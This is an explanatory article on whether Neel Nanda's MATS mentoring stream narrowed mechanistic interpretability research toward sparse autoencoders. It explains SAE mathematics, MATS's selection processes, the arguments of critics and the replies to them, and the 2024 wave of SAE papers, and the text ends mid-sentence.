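# Did one mentor narrow mechanistic interpretability? Neel Nanda's MATS stream and the sparse autoencoder wave

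## How MATS and Neel Nanda's stream work

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Since 2022 he has also trained newcomers to the field through MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that places people new to AI safety with research mentors for about three months, often with an extension. Each mentor or team of mentors selects and supervises a group of fellows (formerly called scholars), known as a stream. About 60 people have worked with Nanda this way. In 2024 many of them studied sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal state into readable parts. In March 2025 Nanda's DeepMind team made the technique a lower priority. Critics worry that such a large stream tied a small field to one person's priorities.

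### What the scholars study

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network automatically, so the people who build one do not know how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. On the podcast AXRP in early 2023, Nanda compared it to recovering source code from a compiled program, which people can barely read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the most ambitious form of this aim as a complete specification of what the network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

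Nanda managed something close to this for a very small network. It had one layer and only added two whole numbers modulo 113, which is arithmetic on a clock face with 113 hours. He found that the network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and then combined the two rotations. He described the work in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. It is easy to fool oneself even with toy networks, and he admitted in the interview that a follow-up paper with one of his scholars, which extended the idea to other mathematical groups, might have got the algorithm wrong.

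Language models are much harder. At every layer, a language model holds its working state for each piece of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers mostly can't read concepts directly from this list, because a single number may rise for several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept takes up a direction (a pattern across many numbers) and the directions overlap.

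A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Call the activation x, a list of d numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each of m dictionary entries is present, where m is usually many times larger than d:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so that an entry is either absent or present to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, adds the entries back up into an approximate copy of x:

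x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + c

Each v is a learned direction of length 1, and c is a learned constant. One entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is active on some inputs and silent on the rest, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

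The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active latent in proportion to its strength. The researcher picks λ. A larger λ buys fewer active latents at the cost of a worse copy. (Several later variants enforce sparsity by other means, but the trade-off is the same.)

A toy case with three numbers and four latents shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v₃ = (0, 0, 1) and v₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with c at zero. Suppose latent 1 tends to be active on French text and latent 2 on contracts. The activation is x = (2.3, 2.4, 0.04), and the encoder returns 0.5 for latent 1, 3 for latent 2 and zero for the others. The decoder computes

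0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 2.4, 0)

so the activation reads as "mostly contract, slightly French". The copy misses the last number by 0.04, an error of 0.0016. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.35 and the loss 0.3516. Switching on latent 3 at a strength of 0.04 would make the copy perfect, but the loss would rise to 0.354, so a well-trained SAE leaves the small remainder out. Real SAEs do the same with thousands of numbers and dictionaries of tens of thousands of latents or more.

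The loss rewards only faithful copying with few active latents. Researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent matches a human concept and, separately, whether the latents are useful for a practical task. A new technique is compared with a baseline, a simpler or better-established method that it has to beat before anyone has a reason to prefer it. For SAEs, the baseline is often a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. Linear probes are older than SAEs and take less compute, but unlike SAEs, they require someone to decide in advance what to look for and to collect the labels.

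### How MATS pairs scholars with mentors

MATS began in late 2021 with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger as its original mentor. Nanda said on The Inside View that Hubinger took on seven people and spent his Fridays with them. By October 2023, when MATS invited applications for the coming winter, it had supported 155 scholars and 26 mentors. In its call for winter 2027 applications, which closed in September 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. The core of the programme is a full-time research phase, which lasted ten weeks in early 2024 and now lasts twelve. During this phase, scholars usually meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. More than 80% of scholars who apply for a six-to-twelve-month extension now get one.

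According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, an account by programme staff Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS chose its mentors first and then selected scholars to each mentor's specifications. It did this mainly because it believed mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their own projects. Another reason was that the number of places depended on funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

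When choosing mentors, MATS's executive asked how much a research agenda (a line of research with its own central question, methods and reasons for expecting it to help) would reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It also considered what trusted experts thought of the mentor and the agenda, whether the work might lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one, and how backing the mentor would shape the wider field. At the time, MATS had about 60 scholars a round, and all of AI safety had roughly 500 technical researchers. Rocket and colleagues recognized that too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the make-up of the field, and they later concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in that cohort.

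Money was short that winter, so the executive allotted places by estimating how much an additional scholar would add under each mentor. A new mentor's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth.

Prospective scholars applied to a particular mentor, who set the questions and read the answers. David Dalrymple, one of that winter's mentors, asked for each candidate's favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system. Questions like that favour applicants who already know the mentor's subject. Of 429 applicants, 63 reached the research phase, and acceptance rates ran from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Mentors also differed in how much they directed scholars' work. Most often the mentor "shaped" the scholar's project, but some assigned a topic or offered a list to choose from.

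So any MATS mentor's priorities, not just Nanda's, could influence the research when MATS chose the mentor, when the mentor chose the scholars, and when mentor and scholar settled on a project.

MATS has since centralised part of the process. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis generated in May 2026 from MATS application data, reports that streams reviewed their own applicants in the seventh and eighth cohorts. MATS added some central review in the ninth and made it standard in the tenth, in summer 2026. For winter 2027, MATS screened applicants centrally before they applied to streams, using standard tests of research taste and technical skill for empirical researchers. Mentors then ranked their applicants, and a matching process combined those rankings with the applicants' own. Mentors still have a large say, but they choose from a pool that MATS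 has already filtered. Nanda is the exception, because his selection runs in parallel to the central one, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analysis.

### Nanda's route and his selection process

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and did several research internships. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work with Chris Olah, who led mechanistic interpretability when it was a tiny subfield. He left to do independent research and write teaching materials, and joined DeepMind in early 2023.

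Nanda mentored in the evenings. On The Inside View in 2023, he said that he had nine mentees at once and that about two hours of his time per project each week was enough to produce good research. He called himself a fairly hands-off mentor who held a weekly check-in, suggested experiments and helped people who were stuck. He also thought mentoring had prepared him to take a larger role in leading DeepMind's team. He estimated offhand that there were 30 to 50 people in mechanistic interpretability. If that was roughly right, his nine mentees were a sizeable part of the field.

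Nanda's stream has its own timetable and entrance test. For winter 2023-24, he asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and to show him their work. Thirty people then entered the remote training, which ran from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Another 14 audited it, knowing they could not go on to the research phase. Rocket and colleagues do not count the auditors as trainees, and knew of none who completed the research sprint at the end.

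Trainees spent the first three weeks learning the subject. They watched Nanda do research live, brainstormed open problems with him and heard him lecture on core techniques and SAEs. They programmed in pairs, and one discussion group discussed the question "Is Mech Interp Useful?" Reading groups read papers on the mathematics of transformers (the architecture behind modern language models), on one circuit inside a language model and on superposition in toy models. They also read *Towards Monosemanticity*, published only that October, in which researchers at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer language model.

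The last two weeks were a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose his scholars mainly on how they did in it. Ten of the 30 went on to Berkeley in January 2024, where they made up about a sixth of the cohort. The pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects, so two people could spend months on a topic they had picked in December, days after lectures on SAEs. The lectures may not have caused the choice, since anyone following the field that autumn would have come across *Towards Monosemanticity*. Joseph Bloom, one of that winter's scholars, wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with SAEs, according to his profile in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. He now heads model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

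The later format is similar but a little more demanding. For the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. Around 32 people would enter a five-week online "exploration phase", again ending with a two-week sprint in pairs, and around eight would go on to twelve weeks in person. Each pair has a 90-minute weekly check-in and writes a paper, usually aimed at a leading machine learning conference. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), a notice from MATS's staff, lists the same numbers for the next round, with exploration from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and research from 1 June to 21 August.

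Nanda's preferences for applicants' work have changed more than the format. According to his biography on the stream's MATS page, *Neel Nanda*, he began to grow more pessimistic in mid-2024 about ambitious interpretability, the aim of reverse-engineering most or all of what a model computes. By August 2025 he was telling applicants that SAEs were a useful tool, but that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. He accepted any application that showed strong research skill, but he supplied a long list of suggested problems and said he would be more excited by work that matched his own interests. That December he and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had changed direction and would try to directly solve problems on the path to safe advanced AI and measure its progress empirically. Not every applicant followed him; *My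 Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*, a published entry for the summer 2026 round, studies latents, including which training documents push a pair of them together or apart.

### How large the stream is

The table gives the rounds for which figures are available. Those for 2026 are the numbers announced in advance.

| Round | Remote training or exploration phase | Research phase |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 22 completed it | 9 |
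| Winter 2023-24 | 30 entered, plus 14 auditors | 10 |
| Winter 2026 | about 32 | about 8 |
| Summer 2026 | about 32 | about 8 |

The stream's research phase has stayed roughly the same size while MATS has grown. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort. If Nanda's eight participants are among the 120, they make up about one in fifteen, compared with nearly one in six for his ten in early 2024. Any influence the stream had on the programme as a whole was probably stronger in 2024 than it is now.

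The total is still large for one mentor. By Nanda's own count in August 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former scholars were by then doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies. In 2026 MATS put the number of scholars he had worked with at about 60, though an older biography on the same page still gives about 50. With eight to ten scholars a round, these totals are consistent with counting only people who reached the research phase. Many more have learned the curriculum through the month of training.

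Some of those trainees go on to work with other mentors. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who did not advance past Nanda's exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it, and he helped eight to ten more write papers from their sprint projects. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's scholars in 2023, now works for him at DeepMind and runs his own MATS stream. For summer 2026, Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda could not take.

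*Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, gives a rough measure of this overlap. In the summer 2026 round, 23 of Nanda's trainees also appeared in MATS's regular applicant pool. At least one stream ranked 13 of them (57%) as people it wanted, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached mentor review. Fourteen of the 23 had fallen below the cut-off on MATS's central score, and eight of those 14 were among the 13 ranked. The sample is tiny, and some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own, so the figures don't establish how much weight other mentors give to his training.

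## The charge that one mentor narrowed the field, and the replies

The worry is agenda concentration, in which a large share of a field's researchers work on one research agenda or on one person's priorities. No critic appears to have published the full case against Nanda's stream by name, so readers have to piece it together from partial statements, most of which are about MATS or interpretability in general.

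A few critics come close to making this charge. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, challenged Nanda directly in August 2023, but over his list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Segerie disagreed with most of them and thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. After Nanda publicly changed course, a long-standing sceptic of the field complained of its "genius worship", but was referring to Chris Olah. In an online argument about why interpretability is so popular, one participant suggested that AI companies sponsor mentoring in it partly because the trainees make good engineering hires. Another doubted that Nanda's stream was subsidised because of DeepMind's hiring needs. Their dispute was about companies' motives and hardly touched on the range of research.

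### The charge at full strength

The entry task comes first and requires ten hours or more of work on mechanistic interpretability. People who would rather study something else drop out at this stage. Some unsuccessful applicants, though, have told Nanda they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a career in research.

Trainees then spend about a month on Nanda's curriculum, which in winter 2023-24 included his lectures on SAEs. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability beforehand, so they presumably got much of their view of the field from him.

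Trainees next choose projects. In August 2025 Nanda told applicants that his main role was to "lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own", by which he meant helping them pick a good problem, design a clean experiment and recognise a dead end. During the sprint, his suggestions carry weight whether or not he wants them to, because trainees know that he wrote the list of suggested problems and will also choose who goes on to the research phase.

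Nanda supervises the paper each pair writes and is usually a co-author. He also has some say in who stays for the extension. Rocket and colleagues list the mentor's endorsement among the things MATS considered in that decision, along with a graded research plan and outside funding. Alumni take jobs at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, and at least one, Arthur Conmy, has become a MATS mentor.

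All supervisors influence their students, but the charge is that Nanda supervised so many newcomers that his mistakes became the field's. Sixty researchers who learned the subject from the same person are more likely to overrate the same technique at the same time, and to take longer to find out, than sixty who came to it separately. Researchers who came to it separately would be wrong about different things, and some would notice what the others had missed. The field allegedly overrated SAEs in this way in 2024.

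### How many people it involves

Rocket and colleagues at MATS raised the worry in general terms, warning that too many mentors with one style of research could change the make-up of the field. A single cohort was equal in size to 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers in AI safety. Nanda's ten scholars, about a sixth of the winter 2023-24 cohort, were equal to 2%.

The roughly 60 people Nanda has supervised make up less than 12% of the field. Each round was equal to 2% of the field, so their share would be 12% if they had all stayed and the field had not grown. But it has grown, and some of them have surely moved on.

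Within mechanistic interpretability alone, though, ten newcomers a round was a large number, since Nanda guessed that the field had 30 to 50 people in early 2023. It soon grew much larger. Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counted him among the top few people who had helped the field grow from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds in five years.

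The stream might have narrowed AI safety by drawing people into mechanistic interpretability who would otherwise have done other safety research, or it might have narrowed mechanistic interpretability by drawing its researchers towards one technique. Ten scholars a round are too few to change the make-up of AI safety much, but they could quite easily change what a field of 50 people works on.

### Complaints about MATS's portfolio

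The published complaints are mostly about AI safety as a whole. In the summer 2023 MATS round, a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One reader commented that this didn't look like a broad portfolio, and feared that MATS was favouring projects with clear feedback "at the detriment of more speculative and more neglected agendas". When asked what proportions would be better, the reader suggested maybe half those figures or even less, especially for evaluations.

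MATS answered that projects which frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value, and that it backed speculative work mainly for what it might uncover. It pointed to several speculative agendas from the same summer, including agent foundations, the theory of idealised decision-makers, and activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations. MATS also said that its choice of mentors was limited partly by what funders liked, and that it had turned down only about two people who had offered to mentor.

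The reader's worry looked more justified one round later. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of scholars' talks in winter 2023-24, and interpretability of all kinds in 52%. It filled the first day of the closing symposium. Rocket and colleagues concluded that MATS should reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability, but they wanted more work in other areas, including evaluations, which the reader had thought the most overrepresented of all.

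In a comment beneath their account, Akash, who worked in AI policy, complained that MATS was producing too many people who wanted to join the big AI companies and too few for governance. Akash wrote that a cohort's research interests are "a function of the program and its selection process", so MATS could not treat them as outside its control. This is close to the causal claim in the charge, but Akash applied it to the whole programme rather than to one mentor.

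Ryan Kidd, who managed the retrospective for MATS, granted part of the point. He said scholars seemed to prefer to continue with their current agenda, which might be unsurprising given how hard they had competed to work on it. In the same thread, Nanda defended safety jobs at the AI companies and said that, in his experience, scholars often want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS, though not always. He is well placed to know, so his remark is useful evidence on the last step of the charge, that alumni carry the approach into their careers.

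### The December 2023 dialogue

Nanda faced more direct pressure over his scholars' work in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate published by Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued the sceptical side. The debate appeared on 1 December, in the second week of that winter's training phase.

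Shlegeris told Nanda that their arguments had "immediate implications for your research, and the research of your scholars". He wanted the scholars either to do something immediately useful with a model's internals or to test the central hopes of ambitious interpretability, rather than scale mediocre explanations up to bigger models. Nanda hoped the conversation would produce concrete projects, "especially things I could give to my new army of MATS scholars", presumably the 30 trainees, who were due to start their sprint about ten days later.

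Much of the debate was about how good an explanation has to be. One way to score an explanation of a single component is to measure how much of the model's performance it preserves. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 3.00, and replacing the component's output with its average raises the error to 3.10. Researchers then substitute the output their explanation predicts, and the error falls to 3.03. The explanation has removed 0.07 of the 0.10 increase, so it scores 70%.

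Nanda's best example came from three of his scholars, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing, who had studied a component of GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, that discourages it from repeating earlier words. Their explanation recovered 77% in a loose version and 30% to 40% in a more specific one. Shlegeris thought this fell far short. He argued that even a weak model gets most of the way to a strong one's score, so an explanation can score well and still leave out everything that makes the strong model more capable. Greenblatt thought explanations of large models should recover around 99%. He roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Nanda found that compelling, but suspected that the differences that matter for safety lie in a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't.

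Nanda said that current explanations might be a mess because of superposition, in which case very good SAEs could make things clearer. He added that this might be naive, and that he would be pretty surprised if an SAE reached the precision his critics were asking for. Shlegeris called this hope coherent but said it needed its own argument, since the results so far did not support it.

Nanda most wanted his scholars to take on projects about model behaviour: why models hallucinate, why they refuse requests, and why some prompts get round a refusal. In his sketch of the refusal project, scholars would find the internal parts of Llama 2 7B Chat that most affect whether it refuses, train SAEs on the output of those parts, and then, he joked, "hope really hard that the resulting features are interpretable".

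Greenblatt liked the idea of such projects but wanted serious comparisons with other methods. For example, he would just train a linear probe to detect when a model was being deceptive. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would trust an SAE latent somewhat more if he could find one.

Andy Arditi's post of 8 December reports initial experiments on refusal in that same model and links to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Arditi had probably started the experiments before the suggestion was made, since the post appeared within a week of it.

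Shlegeris also proposed a project for the scholars. They would pick a task that a big model does far better than a small one, work out an explanation of how the big model does it, and add that explanation to the small model, aiming to get it 80% of the way to the big one's performance. He expected them to fail, but thought Nanda would learn something about one of his own favourite arguments. Everyone in the debate seems to have assumed that persuading Nanda would change what a group of newcomers worked on. That supports the charge as far as his influence goes, but Nanda was asking his critics what to assign, which makes it harder to argue that he imposed a fixed programme.

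In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq made some of the sharpest criticism of SAEs. He imagined a model that draws animals. The first half works out which animal the user wants and passes on fifty numbers for things like furriness, size and length of tail. The second half draws from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", although nothing in that half uses the concept of a giraffe. The SAE would give a readable description of the data but miss how the model draws.

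The blogger nostalgebraist replied that a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time, so a sparse description is more reasonable for it than for the animal model. Sam Marks reported that he and two colleagues had randomised a small language model's weights and trained SAEs on the result. Those SAEs looked much worse than SAEs trained on the intact model, so SAEs seem to pick up something the model has learned.

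Researchers, including Nanda, were therefore disputing the technique in public before his winter scholars started their research phase. If his stream crowded out the alternatives, it did so even though researchers already knew about them.

In April 2024 Greenblatt returned to the subject in a comment on a new SAE-based agenda by Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor. He called this kind of work a decent bet overall, but gave it about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up research. He was worried because the field was "massive" and many people seemed to think it was much further along than its results showed, but he didn't say who had recruited people to it. Sharkey answered that SAEs were the best tool available for the purpose, and that scientists usually learn something by using imperfect methods.

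### Replies that dispute the facts

Applicants may have wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability before Nanda had any influence over them. Rocket and colleagues describe strong interest in it among would-be scholars and mentors. One participant in the argument about the field's popularity was confident that many young researchers choose it because it also prepares them for well-paid engineering jobs. On this view, Nanda met a demand that already existed. That is plausible but hard to separate from the charge, because he had been writing public teaching materials before many of these people applied, and some of them probably got their interest from him.

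By a rough count from the cohort figures, mechanistic interpretability nearly doubled within MATS, from 12 of 60 scholars (a fifth) in summer 2023 to about 23 of 63 (37%) in winter 2023-24. Nanda's stream grew only from nine scholars to ten, so nearly all of the growth came from other mentors' streams. About a quarter of the 53 winter scholars outside his stream were working on mechanistic interpretability.

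This estimate is crude because the earlier figure counts projects and the later one counts talks, some scholars worked in pairs, and MATS may have defined the category differently in the two rounds. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for his stream to account for most of the rise. He could still have influenced the other streams through his writing or through trainees who later joined them.

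Another reply is that mentors don't dictate projects. In the winter cohort, mentors more often shaped a scholar's project than assigned one. That finding covers all the mentors, so it doesn't show how Nanda worked, but he describes himself as fairly hands-off, which fits the pattern.

But a mentor could narrow the field without giving orders. A mentor who leads a team in a subject can change a great deal by shaping the work of a scholar who is new to it. One scholar that winter, whose mentor's name MATS withheld, praised the mentor's advice on research directions and thought they would have done far less valuable work alone. Most people would call that good mentoring, but it is also the kind of influence that critics worry about.

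Many fewer MATS mentors reported advancing their own agenda than had expected to. This was the largest gap Rocket and colleagues found when they asked mentors which benefits they had expected from mentoring and which they had received. The staff attributed it to first-time mentors hoping for more than could be done in ten weeks. Nanda was not a first-time mentor, and his scholars arrived with a month of training and a project already under way, so the finding may apply less to him than to most.

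The discussion group on the subject's usefulness suggests that his training also made room for criticism. Itamar Pres, who took part in the summer 2023 training, said that it had sharpened his "skepticism and epistemic rigour" and left him eager to do more. Jay Bailey, who wasn't chosen for the in-person phase in an earlier round, said the process had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue the subject in the long term. MATS picked these testimonials to publish, so they are bound to be favourable, but they suggest that some trainees used the month to assess the field as well as learn it.

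### Replies that dispute the harm

Even if the charge is right about Nanda's influence, that influence may not have done any damage. Mentors were scarce, and if nobody else would have supervised these newcomers, his stream took nothing away from other agendas.

This reply is strongest for the period before the SAE wave and gets weaker during it. It fits summer 2023, when MATS had turned away only about two would-be mentors. MATS also approached seven governance and strategy researchers for that round, and only one was interested. By the following winter, money was short and most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for, so another mentor could have used a funded place that went to Nanda's stream. For winter 2024-25, according to *MATS mentor selection*, an account of how the programme chooses, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars between them, while MATS expected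 to have 80 places. Some of the 87 may not have been good enough, and a new mentor's first scholar might learn less than Nanda's tenth, but by then newcomers had other people to work with.

A related reply looks at what the scholars would have done otherwise. Rocket and colleagues asked the whole winter cohort to imagine that MATS did not exist:

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
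| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Without MATS, only eight people expected to be doing alignment research with a mentor, and most of them were students. MATS therefore looks like a clear gain for the individual scholars. After the previous round, all 17 scholars who answered an optional question said they would have spent the summer less usefully without the program, though people who answer optional questions tend to be the satisfied ones.

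The effect on the range of research is less obvious. Somebody working alone might have stumbled on a direction that no mentor was offering, and a field can miss such directions without anyone noticing. Or they might have done much the same work, but less well. One scholar in the survey expected to be "doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". If that answer was typical, MATS improved the research without changing its subject. The figures also cover a whole cohort, and people who had just spent a month training with Nanda might have answered differently.

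Defenders can also point to the trainees who did not get into his research phase and, after getting help from him, worked under other MATS mentors. That looks like the opposite of concentration. A critic would reply that these trainees brought what he had taught them to their new streams. Both could be true, and nobody seems to have compared what the trainees went on to study with what their new streams were already doing.

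Finally, a stream can add to the range of research. One mentor told MATS that its scholars had been responsible for "the whole line of steering vectors", directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change how it behaves. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist, hired a scholar to work on her own agenda. A stream might swell a popular subject, but it can also keep an unpopular one going or start a new one. Much therefore depends on how MATS divides its places among mentors, since Nanda could ask for ten scholars but needed MATS to agree.

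### Cause, range and cost

Three questions divide the two sides, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether the same people would have worked on SAEs in 2024 if Nanda had not been mentoring. In December 2023 he was trying to interest scholars in hallucinations, refusals and jailbreaks, with SAEs as one possible tool, so his stated wishes don't fully explain what followed. Newcomers encountered his lectures on SAEs and the laboratories' first papers on them at about the same time, so timing alone can't separate the two influences. A good test would compare his scholars with similar newcomers who never trained under him.

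The second question is whether the field's range of research shrank. If ten out of 100 researchers work on an agenda and the field grows to 200, the agenda's share halves even if the same ten continue their work. The jump from a fifth of MATS projects to 37% of talks is a change in share. To show a real loss, critics would need to find agendas that shrank, ended or failed to start because newcomers and money went to SAEs.

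Even if Nanda's influence led people to work on SAEs and other work suffered, the choice may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. Greenblatt doubted that mechanistic interpretability would succeed but still thought it deserved some resources. He also said it might be good practice for more useful work, even if it did little for safety itself. Scholars who spent 2024 on SAEs learned to run experiments and write papers, and they could apply those skills to other work afterwards.

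By July 2025 Nanda had conceded some of this. In his summary of their interview, Wiblin calls SAEs the field's biggest bet, says they had not lived up to initial expectations, and describes mechanistic interpretability as "probably too popular relative to other alignment research", but he also lists reasons why the field still needs people. These views are consistent, since too many newcomers may have chosen the subject over other alignment work even if one more good researcher in it would still be useful. The critics' argument about what was lost depends on what those newcomers would have done instead, and the survey of the winter cohort suggests that many of them would not have done safety research under another mentor.

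## What set off the 2024 projects on sparse autoencoders

Other researchers published the founding SAE papers in autumn 2023, and the SAE papers from Nanda's stream followed in 2024. This suggests that the stream didn't set off the wave of SAE research. It is harder to tell how much the stream added to work that was already growing.

### From the first papers to Gemma Scope

The mathematics behind SAEs goes back at least to research on vision in the 1990s. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To check whether the latents made sense, they had a larger model describe each one from text that activated it, then scored how accurately the model could use that description to predict the latent's activity on other text.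 SAE latents scored better on average than neurons or the directions that older statistical methods find, though most of the advantage had gone by the last layer. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some of the descriptions were close to useless.

Hoagy Cunningham, this paper's first author, listed MATS as one of his affiliations, so MATS had some part in starting the wave. But nothing in the author list connects the paper to Nanda's stream. Nanda was not an author, and the work built on earlier research by the last author, Lee Sharkey, who was then at the safety organisation Apollo Research.

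Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and Nanda's winter trainees were reading it within weeks. His own papers had been on other topics. The bibliography site dblp lists 12 preprints he co-wrote in 2023, and none has sparse autoencoders in its title.

Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed direction quickly. In an April 2024 update, the team wrote that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It modelled the update on the informal notes that Anthropic was publishing under titles such as *Circuits Updates* (2024), and it had spent part of its time trying to replicate ideas from those notes. One was "ghost grads", a trick for reviving latents that never activate, which did worse than the existing method until the team modified it. Although Nanda led a rival team, he was largely working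 on questions that Anthropic had raised.

That month the DeepMind team also released Gated SAEs, which correct a flaw in the original design: the sparsity penalty pushes every latent's strength down a little. Suppose one latent is active and its true strength is 3. With λ = 0.1, the SAE chooses the strength f that minimises

(3 − f)² + 0.1f

and the minimum is at f = 2.95. A Gated SAE avoids this by splitting the encoder in two. One part decides which latents are active and pays the penalty, while the other estimates their strengths and doesn't pay.

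Then the large AI companies showed that the technique could work at scale. In May Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs with up to about 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In June OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which included an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. It used a design called TopK, which has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation. In July the DeepMind team introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold and counts as zero below it.

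Training SAEs for a whole model was too expensive for most people outside these companies. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gave this as the reason for releasing a free set in August. The set covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and some layers of the 27-billion version. All ten authors worked at DeepMind, and Nanda was listed last. The release probably shaped what newcomers studied at least as much as his mentoring did, because anybody could download it, whereas he could supervise only a few people. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models. Its first author is Callum McDougall, one of Nanda's former scholars.

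Anthropic was also recruiting. It reported in April 2024 that its interpretability team had grown to 17 people, ten of them hired in 2023, as many as Nanda took into his research phase that winter (Anthropic, 2024). Anyone hoping for a career in interpretability had good reason to learn about SAEs, whether or not they knew Nanda.

### What the scholars did with SAEs

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), the first of the stream's main SAE papers, credits Nanda with the original idea and MATS with part of the funding. The paper appeared in June 2024, after an earlier write-up on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

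Their subject was attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, which work in parallel. Researchers had often tried to give each head one job, but some heads seemed to do several unrelated things. Kissane and colleagues joined up the outputs of all the heads in a layer and trained an SAE on the result. Each latent's direction then consists of one slice per head. They measured how much a head k contributes to latent i by the length of its slice as a share of the total:

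share(i, k) = ‖vᵢ,ₖ‖ / (‖vᵢ,₁‖ + ‖vᵢ,₂‖ + … + ‖vᵢ,ₕ‖)

where h is the number of heads. In a layer with three heads and slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first head gets a share of 60%.

Krzyzanowski then looked by hand at the ten latents with the highest share for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the team estimated that about 90% of the heads perform more than one task. This estimate depends on one person's reading of a small sample of latents, and an SAE can learn misleading ones. The team confirmed one case of a head with multiple tasks without using SAEs. Disabling that head hurt performance on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses, more than disabling any other head in its layer.

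In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) asked how anyone can tell whether an SAE has found the concepts a language model uses when nobody knows what those concepts are. To get around this, they picked a task that researchers already understood well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Three facts about the sentence determine what the model does: the two names and the order in which they first appear.

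With those facts known, Makelov and colleagues could build a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the receiver is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. To make the model treat Susan as the receiver, they subtracted Mary's direction and added Susan's:
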